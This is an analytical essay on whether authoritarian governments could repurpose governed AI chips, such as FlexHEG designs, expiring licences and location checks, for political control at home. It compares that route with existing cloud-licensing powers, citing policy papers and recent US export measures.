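# Would authoritarian states use governed AI chips for political control at home?

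## How AI chips can be made to enforce rules, and what exists today

An AI accelerator is a processor, such as a data-centre GPU, built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. A governed chip is an accelerator with built-in features that report on its use, or enforce rules about its use, on behalf of someone other than the owner. Legislators want such features in order to catch chip smugglers. Researchers have proposed more ambitious versions that would let a regulator check whether an AI developer had kept within a legal limit, or let rival governments verify compliance with a treaty on AI.

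In ambitious proposals for governed AI chips, an outside authority can change the rules after the chips are sold. A chip that enforces a cap on training this year could enforce a different rule next year, chosen by whoever controls the updates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists abuse by authoritarian governments among the risks of centralised control over computing power. How serious that risk is depends first on what the chips can do. As of December 2026, products and bills deal mostly with where chips are, and chips that would restrict how they are used exist only as proposals.

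### Why the accelerator is a point of control

A government could regulate AI through training data, algorithms, finished models or AI chips. The first three are information, which people can copy at almost no cost, while chips are expensive physical objects. Samar Ansari, of the University of Chester, gives the standard argument for starting with chips. Computing power is detectable, because a large training run needs a building and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because sellers can refuse to sell chips. It is quantifiable, because one can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model and treat the total as a rough measure of the model's capability.

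As of 2023, only three companies produced the most advanced logic chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominated production, and Samsung and Intel made the rest. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that can make chips below the 14-nanometre generation. A feature designed into the chips at the production stage reaches every later buyer, wherever the buyer is.

Chip production may not stay concentrated, and AI training may not stay in large clusters. China is investing heavily in making its own chips. Start-ups have also trained models of up to ten billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small compared with the leading ones, and it is unclear whether this kind of training can keep up with the frontier, but the trend works against plans to govern AI through a few large sites.

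### The FlexHEG design

The most thoroughly described governed chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out the concept, and *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), written for the British research funding agency ARIA, goes through the engineering options. Both are proposals for a device that nobody yet manufactures.

The design begins with a sealed enclosure that contains the accelerator, all of its memory, and an auxiliary chip called the secure processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the secure processor, which can read, encrypt or block it. The owner's instructions therefore reach the accelerator only if the secure processor passes them on, whereas a graphics card in an ordinary server takes instructions from whatever software the owner runs.

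The secure processor is a general-purpose computer, so its firmware (the low-level program that it runs) can in principle test any rule that someone can write as code and that the available data can settle. Petrie and colleagues give examples:

- a ceiling on the total operations in a training run, or on the size of the dataset;
- a standard safety evaluation as a compulsory part of any sufficiently large training run;
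- encryption of a finished model so that it runs only on specified devices;
- a valid chip licence, meaning a signed, expiring permission, before the chip will carry out computations in a certain size range.

All of these come from debates about AI safety and arms control, but the hardware runs any firmware that carries the right signatures, whatever purpose the firmware's rules serve.

The scheme depends on those signatures. A key holder, meaning a body whose approval the chip requires, keeps a secret number called a signing key. The chip stores a matching public number. To approve a policy update, which is a change to the rules, the key holder uses the secret number to compute a signature over the update file. The chip uses the public number to check that signature. If anyone has altered the file, even by one character, the check fails and the chip rejects the update. Many devices already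 verify their firmware this way, and some also reject any version whose number is below a stored minimum, which stops an owner from going back to an older, laxer release.

FlexHEG would require several signatures on an update. The chip would hold the public keys of *n* authorised parties and install an update only if at least *k* of them, the quorum, had signed it. With five key holders and a quorum of three, any three could change the chip's rules, and any three could block a change. A quorum of one would let each holder change the rules alone, while a quorum of five would give each holder a veto. Petrie and Aarne add that different kinds of update could need different signatories, and that an update could change the conditions for accepting later updates. The first key holders could therefore add or remove members of the group, or transfer control to someone else.

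Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring each chip to install a signed update at regular intervals, such as every three months. If a chip missed the deadline, its secure processor would block the accelerator from working. The stated purpose is to keep security fixes and rules current, but the requirement would also let key holders shut a chip down without sending it a command. If they stopped signing updates, the chip would stop working by the next deadline. Key holders could also shorten the interval. The designers saw that this could become a ratchet towards ever stricter rules, and proposed a permanent right to fall back on a minimal rule set.

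If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a wipe of all secret data on both chips and burn out microscopic fuses on the accelerator, permanently disabling it. Engineers have not yet established how well any such enclosure would resist a determined state, and the designers expect early versions to compromise on security.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that getting this hardware into data centres would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. Adding it to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of use at the frontier. A manufacturer that began now would finish between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. The estimate is rough, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge for the first stage, and it assumes that old chips will keep losing value as fast as they have recently.

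Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to rewrite the firmware of existing accelerators so that they need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep running. This would require no new hardware, but it would be less secure than FlexHEG and much less precise, since the chip would check for permission and little else. It might still be enough for a government that cares more about switching machines off than about verifying detailed claims.

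### Location, activity and permission to run

An AI chip may be able to show where it is, show what it is doing, or block its own use, and it can have any of these abilities without the others. People arguing about "kill switches" and "backdoors" tend to treat these controls as one thing.

Location is the easiest to verify, and the best method is to time a reply from the chip. A server at a known site sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its own key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the true distance is usually much less, and using several servers in different places narrows the area further.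 Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years. A regulator would learn roughly where the chip was, but not what it was computing.

It is harder to tell what chips are being used for. Outside the chip, cloud companies keep billing records and power meters show when a site is busy, but a meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software classifiers are better at this. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, they identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Those tests took place under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who disguise their work. Counters inside the chip can record how many operations it has performed, but not what the operations were for.

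In attestation, a chip produces a cryptographic statement about its identity, software or workload that others can check. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre accelerator, can already attest that it is a genuine device running approved firmware. Attesting that a training run left out a particular dataset is the sort of workload attestation that Ansari classes as a research problem.

Stopping a chip doesn't require knowing what it is computing. Under offline licensing, a scheme described by researchers at RAND, a GPU whose licence ran out would drop to 1% of its normal performance. The principle has a commercial precedent in Intel processors with features that customers pay to unlock. A more radical design by James Petrie spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip. Each switch counts down a usage allowance and stops its part of the circuit at zero unless a new licence arrives.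 Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100.

The powers can also work together. In what Ansari calls region locking, a chip stops working if it cannot prove its location, so the location check also serves as an off-switch. FlexHEG in its original form, by contrast, would be able to stop a forbidden computation without reporting the attempt. Its designers want no data to leave the device without the owner's consent, and they think it could run on machines with no outside connection.

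### What is ready and what still needs research

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates 20 governance mechanisms by readiness. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or working prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them. Ansari groups the mechanisms under monitoring, verification and enforcement. The table below regroups most of them by the powers just described and keeps Ansari's ratings.

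| Power | Currently deployable | Near-term | Requires R&D, or speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing where chips are | Site inspections; analysis of customs data | Timed location signals in software; a chip registry | Location hardware with strong tamper resistance |
| Showing what chips do | Cloud billing records; workload classifiers with cooperative users; coarse power monitoring | Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Operation counts secure enough for enforcement; workload attestation; proof of how a model was trained; FlexHEG claims |
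| Stopping chips or their users | Suspension of cloud accounts; export controls | Limits on cluster networking, imposed from outside the chip | Chip licences; off-switches; remote disablement; on-chip networking limits; approval of training runs by several parties |

Everything in the "currently deployable" column works from outside the chip. Anyone who loses access to computing power today loses it because a company closed an account or an official refused an export licence. Every method built into the chip that would keep it from running is in the last column.

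Ansari rates hardware-enforced licences as needing research, but rates cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties as speculative, with no prototype and open questions about how to manage the keys and what to do when a signatory fails to respond. If these ratings are right, a chip controlled by a single authority is closer to production than one controlled by a group.

Ansari based the ratings on published work, without testing any hardware, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. A chip company with unpublished designs could be further along than the table suggests.

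### What exists in December 2026

The nearest thing to a governed chip in commercial use is NVIDIA's monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA first described it as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. A small background program, called an agent, runs on each server and streams data to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator can view it on a dashboard. The data cover machine health and load: temperature, power draw, memory use, errors, and how busy each GPU is. NVIDIA says the agent is read-only and cannot change the server's configuration, and the company publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

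Fleet Intelligence also does attestation. At least once a day, the GPU measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. A remote NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper chips, including the H100, send only the health data.

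On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence, a previously voluntary service, for non-US neoclouds, which are companies that mostly rent out GPUs to AI developers. The requirement is meant to let these customers verify the identity and location of their hardware for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* links the change to rules in force since 19 November. Those rules require a licence to ship advanced accelerators to any data centre, in any country, that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies in countries barred from buying the chips.

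It is unclear how strong the location evidence is. TechSpot reported that the dashboard shows the physical location of GPUs in operation. But according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator assigns machines to "compute zones" by hand, and a newly enrolled server appears as unassigned until someone does so. A label typed in by the operator is much weaker proof of location than a timed signal. The requirement, as announced, covers only companies that rent out GPUs, so it would not apply to a ministry or university that runs its own.

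Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, which would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips. The definition is broad and isn't limited to circuitry. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), mentions on-site audits, location trackers and legal attestations (formal declarations, not the cryptographic kind) as possibilities. It estimates that the extra work would require ten full-time staff and cost $12 million up to 2031.

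*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, quotes the main clauses of the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Under that text, Commerce would choose among roughly four kinds of mechanism, any one of which would satisfy the law. It would have a year from enactment to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in an earlier draft. It would also have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms, and up to two more in which it "may" make them compulsory. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks could arrive as late as December 2027, and enhanced ones as late as December 2030, if at all.

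The Act has not become law. Its sponsors hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the plan to attach three export-control measures in July, along with China's objections. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate's text was still the Armed Services Committee's version in October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' texts in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

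The most recent step came on 3 December, when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the defense bill, and that the combined text could appear within days. The final wording of the security mechanism remains open until that text appears, and both chambers still have to vote on the package.

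Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act both help establish where chips are and whether someone has diverted them, and neither imposes rules on how the chips are used. Fleet Intelligence reports how hard each GPU is working, but it does not identify the model or the user and cannot stop a job. The Act leaves room for stronger mechanisms later, though their stated purpose would still be to stop diversion.

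### The question

If chips that can enforce rules on their use reach the market, either as full FlexHEG devices or in the cheaper firmware version, authoritarian states could import them or build their own. The question is whether those states would then use controls built for safety, security or trade policy against political targets at home. The possible targets are dissidents, who might lose access to AI models that the government does not control; universities, whose researchers need computing time and may study subjects that officials dislike; and private firms, which a government could threaten with the loss of the machines they run on. No state is known to have used governed chips in this way. Because no such chips are in general use, the evidence has to come from older technologies and from the controls that these governments already apply to computing.

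## The case that governed chips would give authoritarian states a new instrument

Some of the clearest warnings about governed chips come from people who want AI regulated through its hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue at length for such regulation but warn that it could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) wants FlexHEG-style controls adopted worldwide but names three ways they could be co-opted: to monitor legitimate research, to suppress commercial competitors, and to deny people computing power for political reasons.

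Supporters treat these as risks to manage, but opponents think they are inherent in the hardware. In their view, a government that controlled the chips would have a new kind of power, because it could decide remotely what computing each laboratory or company may do on each machine.

### Why critics expect misuse

Sastry and colleagues write that control over computing is fairly widely distributed today, and that a central authority over large amounts of it would control a resource on which economies and politics increasingly depend. They cite historical work that links centralised power to the suppression of dissent and to bad economic decisions. They also ask how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" could misuse an international registry of AI chips, and want an answer before anyone builds the registry.

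The protections proposed for domestic rules include judicial review, whistleblower protection, inspectors general inside the regulator, and public reports on what the regulator does. Most of these work only where courts and the press are reasonably independent, and importing governed chips does not give a country independent courts. The concern about concentrated power is therefore more serious for authoritarian states than for the United States, where most of the debate takes place.

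*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* is about a bigger scheme than governed chips, in which one authority controls the world's computing power to slow AI down. Whoever ran it would hold great power, because the controls would have to be severe and computing power matters so much. The author, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, sees a substantial risk of a permanently authoritarian society, and thinks the risk is greater when democracies are already weakening.

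It seems hard to deny that such an authority would be powerful, but it is less clear that it would be permanent. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms and cheaper hardware mean people need less computing power each year to reach a given level of AI performance. A regime that ruled through chips would gradually lose control of any particular capability, though it might keep control of the most advanced systems for as long as those needed huge clusters.

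The essay's more relevant point for authoritarian states is that there is probably no way to detect or block only the dangerous uses of AI chips while leaving everyone else's privacy intact. Its author spent months looking for one. AI chips are general-purpose, unlike uranium, with which supporters of chip controls often compare them. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can keep it out of bombs without watching what anybody does with the electricity. Sastry and colleagues, who draw the uranium comparison themselves, concede much of this, writing that no mechanism separates good AI from bad AI.

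A chip has to enforce a safety rule through proxies, such as the size of a job, the number of chips working together, a signature on a model, or a location. A government could use the same proxies just as well to restrict work it dislikes for other reasons.

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an article in an Oxford journal of international affairs, Vipra argues that a government would make the switch through function creep, the spread of a law or technology beyond its original purpose. For example, police forces adopt facial recognition to find missing children, and it soon becomes a tool of mass surveillance. Vipra expects effective chip controls to make it possible, "perhaps even easy", for governments to monitor and shut down computing that they find inconvenient. That could include ordinary business computing in a state that favours some companies over others.

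Vipra also thinks the domestic powers would outlast the policy that created them. If the United States puts controls in the chips it exports, rival countries have a strong reason to develop their own chips, and the controls then fail to restrain those rivals. Governments would still be able to watch people and companies.

Gomes cites Vipra's article as showing that this course is likely rather than speculative, which is more than the article supports. The facial-recognition example shows that repurposing (using a safety, security or trade control against domestic political targets) can happen. One example cannot show how often it happens or whether it would happen with chips.

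Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a chip has to examine a computation to check whether it is malicious. Ball regards this access as at least a security hole required by law and, "at worst, a backdoor" through which the government could watch all AI computing on those chips. As a precedent, Ball cites the Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, which wiretapping systems required by US law helped make possible.

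Ball is writing about American domestic policy, and the objection applies only to chips that let an outsider see the work being run on them. FlexHEG in its original form, for instance, could block a job without reporting it. Depending on the design, a government could gain the power to stop research without the power to watch it, or the reverse.

### How a safety rule becomes a political one

A FlexHEG device would accept any properly signed rule, so turning a safety rule into a political one would require no new hardware and often very little new code.

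| Rule | Safety purpose | Political use | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licence that expires | Disable smuggled or unauthorised chips | Shut a laboratory | Nothing in the code; officials stop renewing |
| Required evaluation | Keep dangerous models out of use | Allow only approved models | The content of the test |
| Workload log | Show that training stayed within a limit | Keep a record of research | The size threshold, and the other records joined to the log |
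| Limit on linked chips | Prevent very large training runs | Cripple a firm | One number, applied to chosen devices |
| Location check | Detect smuggling | Confine computing to approved buildings | The list of approved sites |

The licence is the simplest case, since a chip without a valid one stops or slows down. A regulator that can enforce export controls by refusing to renew a smuggler's licence could close a laboratory the same way. It would not have to announce the decision, and for a while the laboratory might not be able to tell a refusal from a clerical delay.

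Gomes proposes a gentler penalty, in which a chip that misses its regular check-in loses some capabilities but keeps running. This protects owners from accidents and network failures, but gives them little protection from a government that would be content to slow their machines.

A required evaluation takes more work to convert into a tool of political control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the FlexHEG design, describes models that run only on authorised devices, with safeguards against misuse locked in place. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could demand audit results before a customer deploys a model at large scale. A chip enforcing such a requirement would check for a signature confirming that the model had passed, but it could not check what the test covered. Examiners could ask a model how to make a nerve agent or ask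 about a banned political party, and a pass would produce the same kind of signature.

The result would be a list of approved models. It would matter most to people who rely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. No company or official now has to approve each use of such a model, but someone would have to on a governed chip with this rule.

Workload logs are harder to abuse than critics tend to suggest. Gomes wants every training run above a certain size to produce a signed record of the metered quantities and the chips used. That record would not include the subject of the research, and the chip receives only very low-level instructions. To learn who was studying what, officials would have to combine the log with other records. A chip registry would link the hardware to an owner. Know-your-customer checks, which Ansari rates as near-term,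 would add the owners, key personnel and stated purpose of anyone renting large amounts of computing power.

Sastry and colleagues describe a scheme in which developers keep secure logs and later present them to inspectors as proof of what they ran. Such logs would make it harder for a researcher under questioning to lie about a project, because a false account would contradict the machine's record.

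The number of people such a log covers depends on its threshold. Sastry and colleagues want these schemes to exclude small-scale computing. They point to the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, which required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. They thought only large companies would reach that level, not university laboratories. But the same order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained on biological sequence data, because such models might help someone design a pathogen. That exception was reasonable, and it required reports to a government rather than enforcement by a chip. But it also shows that a regulator can write a much stricter rule for one field of research, and a government with other worries could do the same for another field.

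Governments could combine location checks with rules about who may own chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to function. It also proposes limiting small buyers' direct purchases, so that they would rent computing power from large data centres instead. These measures aim to preserve governments' ability to restrain advanced AI. Under an authoritarian government, they would leave universities and start-ups renting from a few data centres that officials could easily supervise.

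Domestic misuse might also need less secure hardware than a treaty would. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations and network traffic, which engineers could adapt to enforce a licence's limits. This would be the cheapest option but also the weakest, because software can access the counters, and Ansari thinks it suits domestic regulation where the owners cooperate. Treaty controls have to withstand tampering by a rival state with its own chip laboratories, whereas a university has far fewer means of tampering, and under an authoritarian government its staff might go to prison for trying. If weak controls are enough for use at home, governments could have chips that work for political control some years before they have chips secure enough for arms control.

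### A university with 512 accelerators

Suppose a university owns 512 accelerators, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed that Sastry and colleagues give for an H100. Its researchers want to train their own model, which will take 10²³ operations. That is a two-hundredth of the figure Sastry and colleagues use for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

The job's running time is the number of operations divided by the combined speed of the chips. The 512 chips together perform about 2.05 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the job takes roughly 488,000 seconds, or 5.7 days.

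The responsible ministry then issues a policy update that lets no more than 16 of the university's chips work together at full speed. Sastry and colleagues describe such a limit as a way to prevent dangerous training runs. Under it, chips in an authorised group communicate freely, but their links to everything outside the group become very slow. Sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the same job now takes about 181 days.

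All 512 chips would still work. The university could divide them into 32 groups of 16 and run as many small jobs as before, such as coursework and modest experiments, but it could no longer train a large model in a reasonable time. A visitor would have trouble noticing the restriction because the chips would still be in use, and the ministry could say that it had only applied a safety limit.

An expired licence would be much cruder. Under the RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, the training job would take 565 days, and everything else on the machines would also run a hundred times slower. The university and everyone who used its computers would notice at once.

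The figure of 181 days assumes the groups of chips can't usefully cooperate, but in practice they might. The methods start-ups have used to train models over ordinary internet connections need much less communication than normal training, and they could recover some of the lost speed. The amount recovered would depend on how slow the ministry made the links between groups, and Sastry and colleagues say the right setting for such a limit still needs research.

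A limit on the total size of a training run would work differently. The university's cluster would need more than 15 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a rule that applied only above that level would never affect it. If the ministry lowered the threshold to 10²³ and changed nothing else, the rule would apply to a job that takes the cluster less than a week.

The ministry could do the same to a start-up with a cluster of this size while leaving a favoured competitor alone. It would need to apply the limit to particular devices and know who owned them. Attestation already depends on each chip having its own identity, and a registry would supply the owners' names. The competitor could then finish 32 training runs in the time the start-up took for one, which is roughly the favouritism Vipra has in mind.

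### Fewer people who could refuse

Shutting down a computing cluster today takes several people. An official writes an order, someone delivers it, and a manager or technician turns off the machines. If the machines belong to a cloud company, its staff close the account. Any of these people could refuse, delay, warn the target or tell a journalist.

The chip would apply a signed policy update even if everyone at the site objected. If the chip ran on an expiring licence, it would stop working unless the licence was renewed, so shutting it down would not require an order.

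Sastry and colleagues count automation as an advantage. It would reduce the need for costly physical enforcement, and they think it would drastically increase the chance of successfully applying a penalty. It would also let regulators act against particular workloads instead of denying people chips altogether. This would be just as useful to a government with political aims. Raiding a laboratory costs money and attracts attention, so a government has some reason to save raids for important targets. If restricting one more laboratory costs almost nothing, it can target minor ones too. The lower cost may matter more than the loss of people who might have refused.

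People would still have to write the firmware, guard the signing keys and track which chips belong to whom. A government can vet a small group more carefully than a large one, but each member is harder to replace, and one key holder who refused to sign might block an update that a hundred technicians could not stop. Secrecy would also be difficult, because professors whose machines slowed down would complain, and engineers might be able to read an update sent to thousands of chips.

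Sastry and colleagues say that enforcement through chips would not work well alone and must be combined with traditional methods. A government would still need police to deal with people using smuggled chips or older ones without controls.

The argument about refusal also depends on refusal protecting people now. Testing this would require cases in which officials, technicians or cloud companies in an authoritarian state refused to cut off someone's computing, or delayed long enough to make a difference. If they nearly always obey, removing them makes repression faster and cheaper without changing who suffers it.

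### The assumption about signing keys

Most of these political uses require the government to hold the signing keys or have power over whoever does. Otherwise it cannot let a licence lapse, because someone else issues the licences, or lower a cluster limit, because the chips will not accept its signature.

The critics mostly worry about key holders other than an authoritarian government that imports chips and controls their rules itself. Vipra is worried about the US government and chip companies deciding how the rest of the world may use its chips. Ball is worried about the US government watching American computing, and the essay on draconian measures warns about an authority with worldwide reach. Even in the licensing scheme that Sastry and colleagues sketch, the regulator approves renewals but the manufacturer could administer them. The critics' reasoning may well apply to an authoritarian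 government that imports chips, but only if that government obtains the keys.

If a foreign government or manufacturer kept the keys, the importing state could not change the rules, and it would depend on machines that foreigners could switch off. Gomes cites a warning by Lennart Heim, who co-led the 2024 paper with Sastry, that a remote off-switch could deter buyers even in allied countries. An authoritarian government would have more reason than an ally to avoid such chips or to insist on its own keys.

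Workload logs are an exception because, if the owner of the chips keeps them, a government can order the owner to hand them over without needing a signing key. The same is true of location records and a registry of chips on its territory. Imported chips could therefore help a government with surveillance even if it had no say over their rules, unless the designers also prevented owners from accessing the logs.

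The critics also assume that the people a government wants to control would need governed chips for their work, and that the government couldn't stop them as easily by other means. The second assumption is more doubtful, since a state that can arrest a researcher or seize a server already has ways to end a project.

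## The case that governed chips would add little to existing powers

Petrie and colleagues, who designed FlexHEG, address the fear that governments would use the chips for surveillance and control in an appendix to their 2024 report. They accept that a government could in principle use them for "more efficient and effective mass surveillance and control", but think this would not differ in kind from what a motivated government could do with cruder tools. For example, a government could let only licensed cloud providers buy powerful AI chips, and order those providers to monitor and control what their customers do.

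As a chain of premises, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The chips would go into data centres and not into personal devices, so they would be of limited use against ordinary political activity.
2. What remains is power over data-centre computing, meaning the ability to see what people run there and to stop it.
3. A determined government can already get that power through licensed cloud providers.
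4. A new way of doing what a government can already do leaves people little worse off.
5. Governed chips would therefore add little to the powers of an authoritarian state.

Petrie and colleagues claim only "no difference in kind" from existing powers. The conclusion that governed chips would add little also depends on assuming that a power that duplicates an existing one is nearly harmless. That assumption is the weakest part of the case, and their own remark about efficiency counts against it.

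### Data centres and personal devices

High-end data-centre AI chips, the kind that would be governed, made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023 (fewer than one in 400,000), according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Controlling them would add almost nothing to a government's ability to read private messages or identify people at a march.

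Governments could, however, extend the controls from data-centre chips to personal ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the policy volume of the FlexHEG series, expects that governments could exempt gaming graphics cards, although the best of these are not dramatically weaker for AI than data-centre chips. It considers adding controls to the most powerful consumer cards if small amounts of computing proved dangerous, but advises against this, largely because nobody could recall the cards already in people's homes. An authoritarian government that made its own chips could still decide to add controls to consumer cards.

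A rule on governed chips can also affect people whose phones do not contain one. When someone asks an AI model a question, an accelerator in a data centre usually computes the answer, so a rule about which models may run there changes what answers people can get. But a government can impose the same rule on the company that runs the service, as China already does.

### Licensed cloud providers as a substitute

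*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how regulators could work through companies that rent out computing power. These companies would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules against those who break them. The proposal is for ordinary AI regulation and stresses privacy, but an authoritarian ministry could use the same arrangement without protecting privacy.

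A government in a hurry would control AI use through cloud providers rather than governed chips, because it would need no new hardware. It would first forbid chip sellers to supply anyone without a licence. Each licensed provider would then have to identify its customers, record what they rent, check whether their use seems to match their declared purpose, and close accounts when the government asks. A provider that refused would lose its licence and its business.

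Some cloud providers offer confidential computing, which lets them run a customer's software without being able to read the customer's data, but the ministry could ban this service.

Governed chips might do one thing that a cloud provider could not easily match, which is to show that no jobs have been hidden. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes "compute accounting", in which chips produce a signed receipt for every job. If the receipts and the recorded idle time add up to the machines' full capacity, there is no room left for an undeclared job. The technique is still a research idea, and it matters only to a government that worries about hidden work.

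The cloud is therefore a good substitute for governed chips when computing is rented. It is a weaker substitute when universities and firms own their machines, because a licensed-cloud rule works by ending that ownership.

Global figures suggest that such owners are a minority. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other owners include smaller cloud companies, firms with their own clusters and research organisations. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the share of AI supercomputer computing power owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. American companies dominate these totals, so the shares inside a given authoritarian state could be quite different.

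Under a licensed-cloud rule, a university could not buy its own cluster. With governed chips, it could buy one and keep its data on site, but could run only what the key holder allowed. Governed chips would therefore ease the trade-off that cloud licensing forces on a government that wants companies to invest in their own machines but also wants control over those machines.

The government could instead license the university as a provider and hold its computing staff responsible. That would close much of the gap, but those staff would be enforcing the rule on their own colleagues.

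### Why "no difference in kind" is not enough

A tool can make repression worse without doing anything new. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI systems in general can extend the reach of authoritarian practices older than AI, lower their cost and obscure who is accountable. For example, police could always follow a suspect through a city, but cameras with facial recognition let them follow many more people with fewer officers.

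The FlexHEG designers have since narrowed their claim. The 2024 appendix applied "no difference in kind" to both chips that verify claims and chips that enforce rules. The 2025 overview, by the same four authors, says only that chips limited to verification would give states no new coercive power. It warns that whoever sets the rules for chips that enforce them can "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices".

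*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that the owner of a verification-only chip could always refuse an illegal demand for proof. But it also says that verification schemes would generally rely on the threat of punishment by other means. An authoritarian state has plenty of those, so a researcher there is unlikely to refuse.

O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious than Petrie and colleagues. They observe that authoritarian governments already use facial recognition and internet censorship, and say the marginal effect of adding governed chips is "unclear", without offering an estimate. That is a fair judgment of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the effect would be small. The comparison is also slightly flawed, because facial recognition finds people and censorship blocks what they read or publish, but neither stops a laboratory from training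 a model. A government that already uses both extensively could still gain something from control over chips.

How much it would gain depends on several practical differences between a chip rule and an order to a cloud company.

Governed chips are expensive to develop but cheap to use, while cloud licensing is cheap to set up but takes some staff time for every order. If a chip scheme costs *F* to build and saves *m* on each order, it pays for itself after *F*/*m* orders. A government with a few dozen targets would not build one for that purpose. But if an export rule or a treaty meant that chips arrived with the controls built in, someone else would have paid most of *F*, and a government that held the keys could start saving almost at once. Petrie and colleagues compare what a government could achieve with chips and with licensing, but not who would pay for each.

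They also argue that governments that came to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology would try to control it even without governed chips, and that the chips would protect privacy and freedom better than inspections and limits on who may buy chips. That may be right if a government would otherwise impose those harsher measures. But some governments would find them too burdensome and do nothing, and governed chips would then increase their control.

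Governed chips may well be slower than the police, who could arrive the morning after a ministry decides to stop a training job. The chips' owner controls what data reach them and could block a "stop" message, so the 2025 overview treats an expiring licence as the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The government has to wait for that licence to run out. In the earlier example, the university's training job needs 5.7 days. Suppose its chips need a signed update every 90 days, and the ministry decides to withhold updates on the day the job starts. If that day falls at random in the cycle, the chance that the chips stop before the job finishes is 5.7/90, or about 6%.

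If licences lasted one day, the job would stop within a day, but the ministry would have to issue a new licence every day for every chip it wanted to keep running, including those in banks and its own offices. O'Gara and colleagues list checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips among the problems that still need research.

**Reliability.** A flaw in a common chip design could let every cluster that uses it escape control, whereas a bribed official lets through only one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varied designs partly for this reason. They also warn that false alarms from tamper sensors could interrupt training in clusters of thousands of chips. A government that relied on the chips would sometimes stop its own work by accident.

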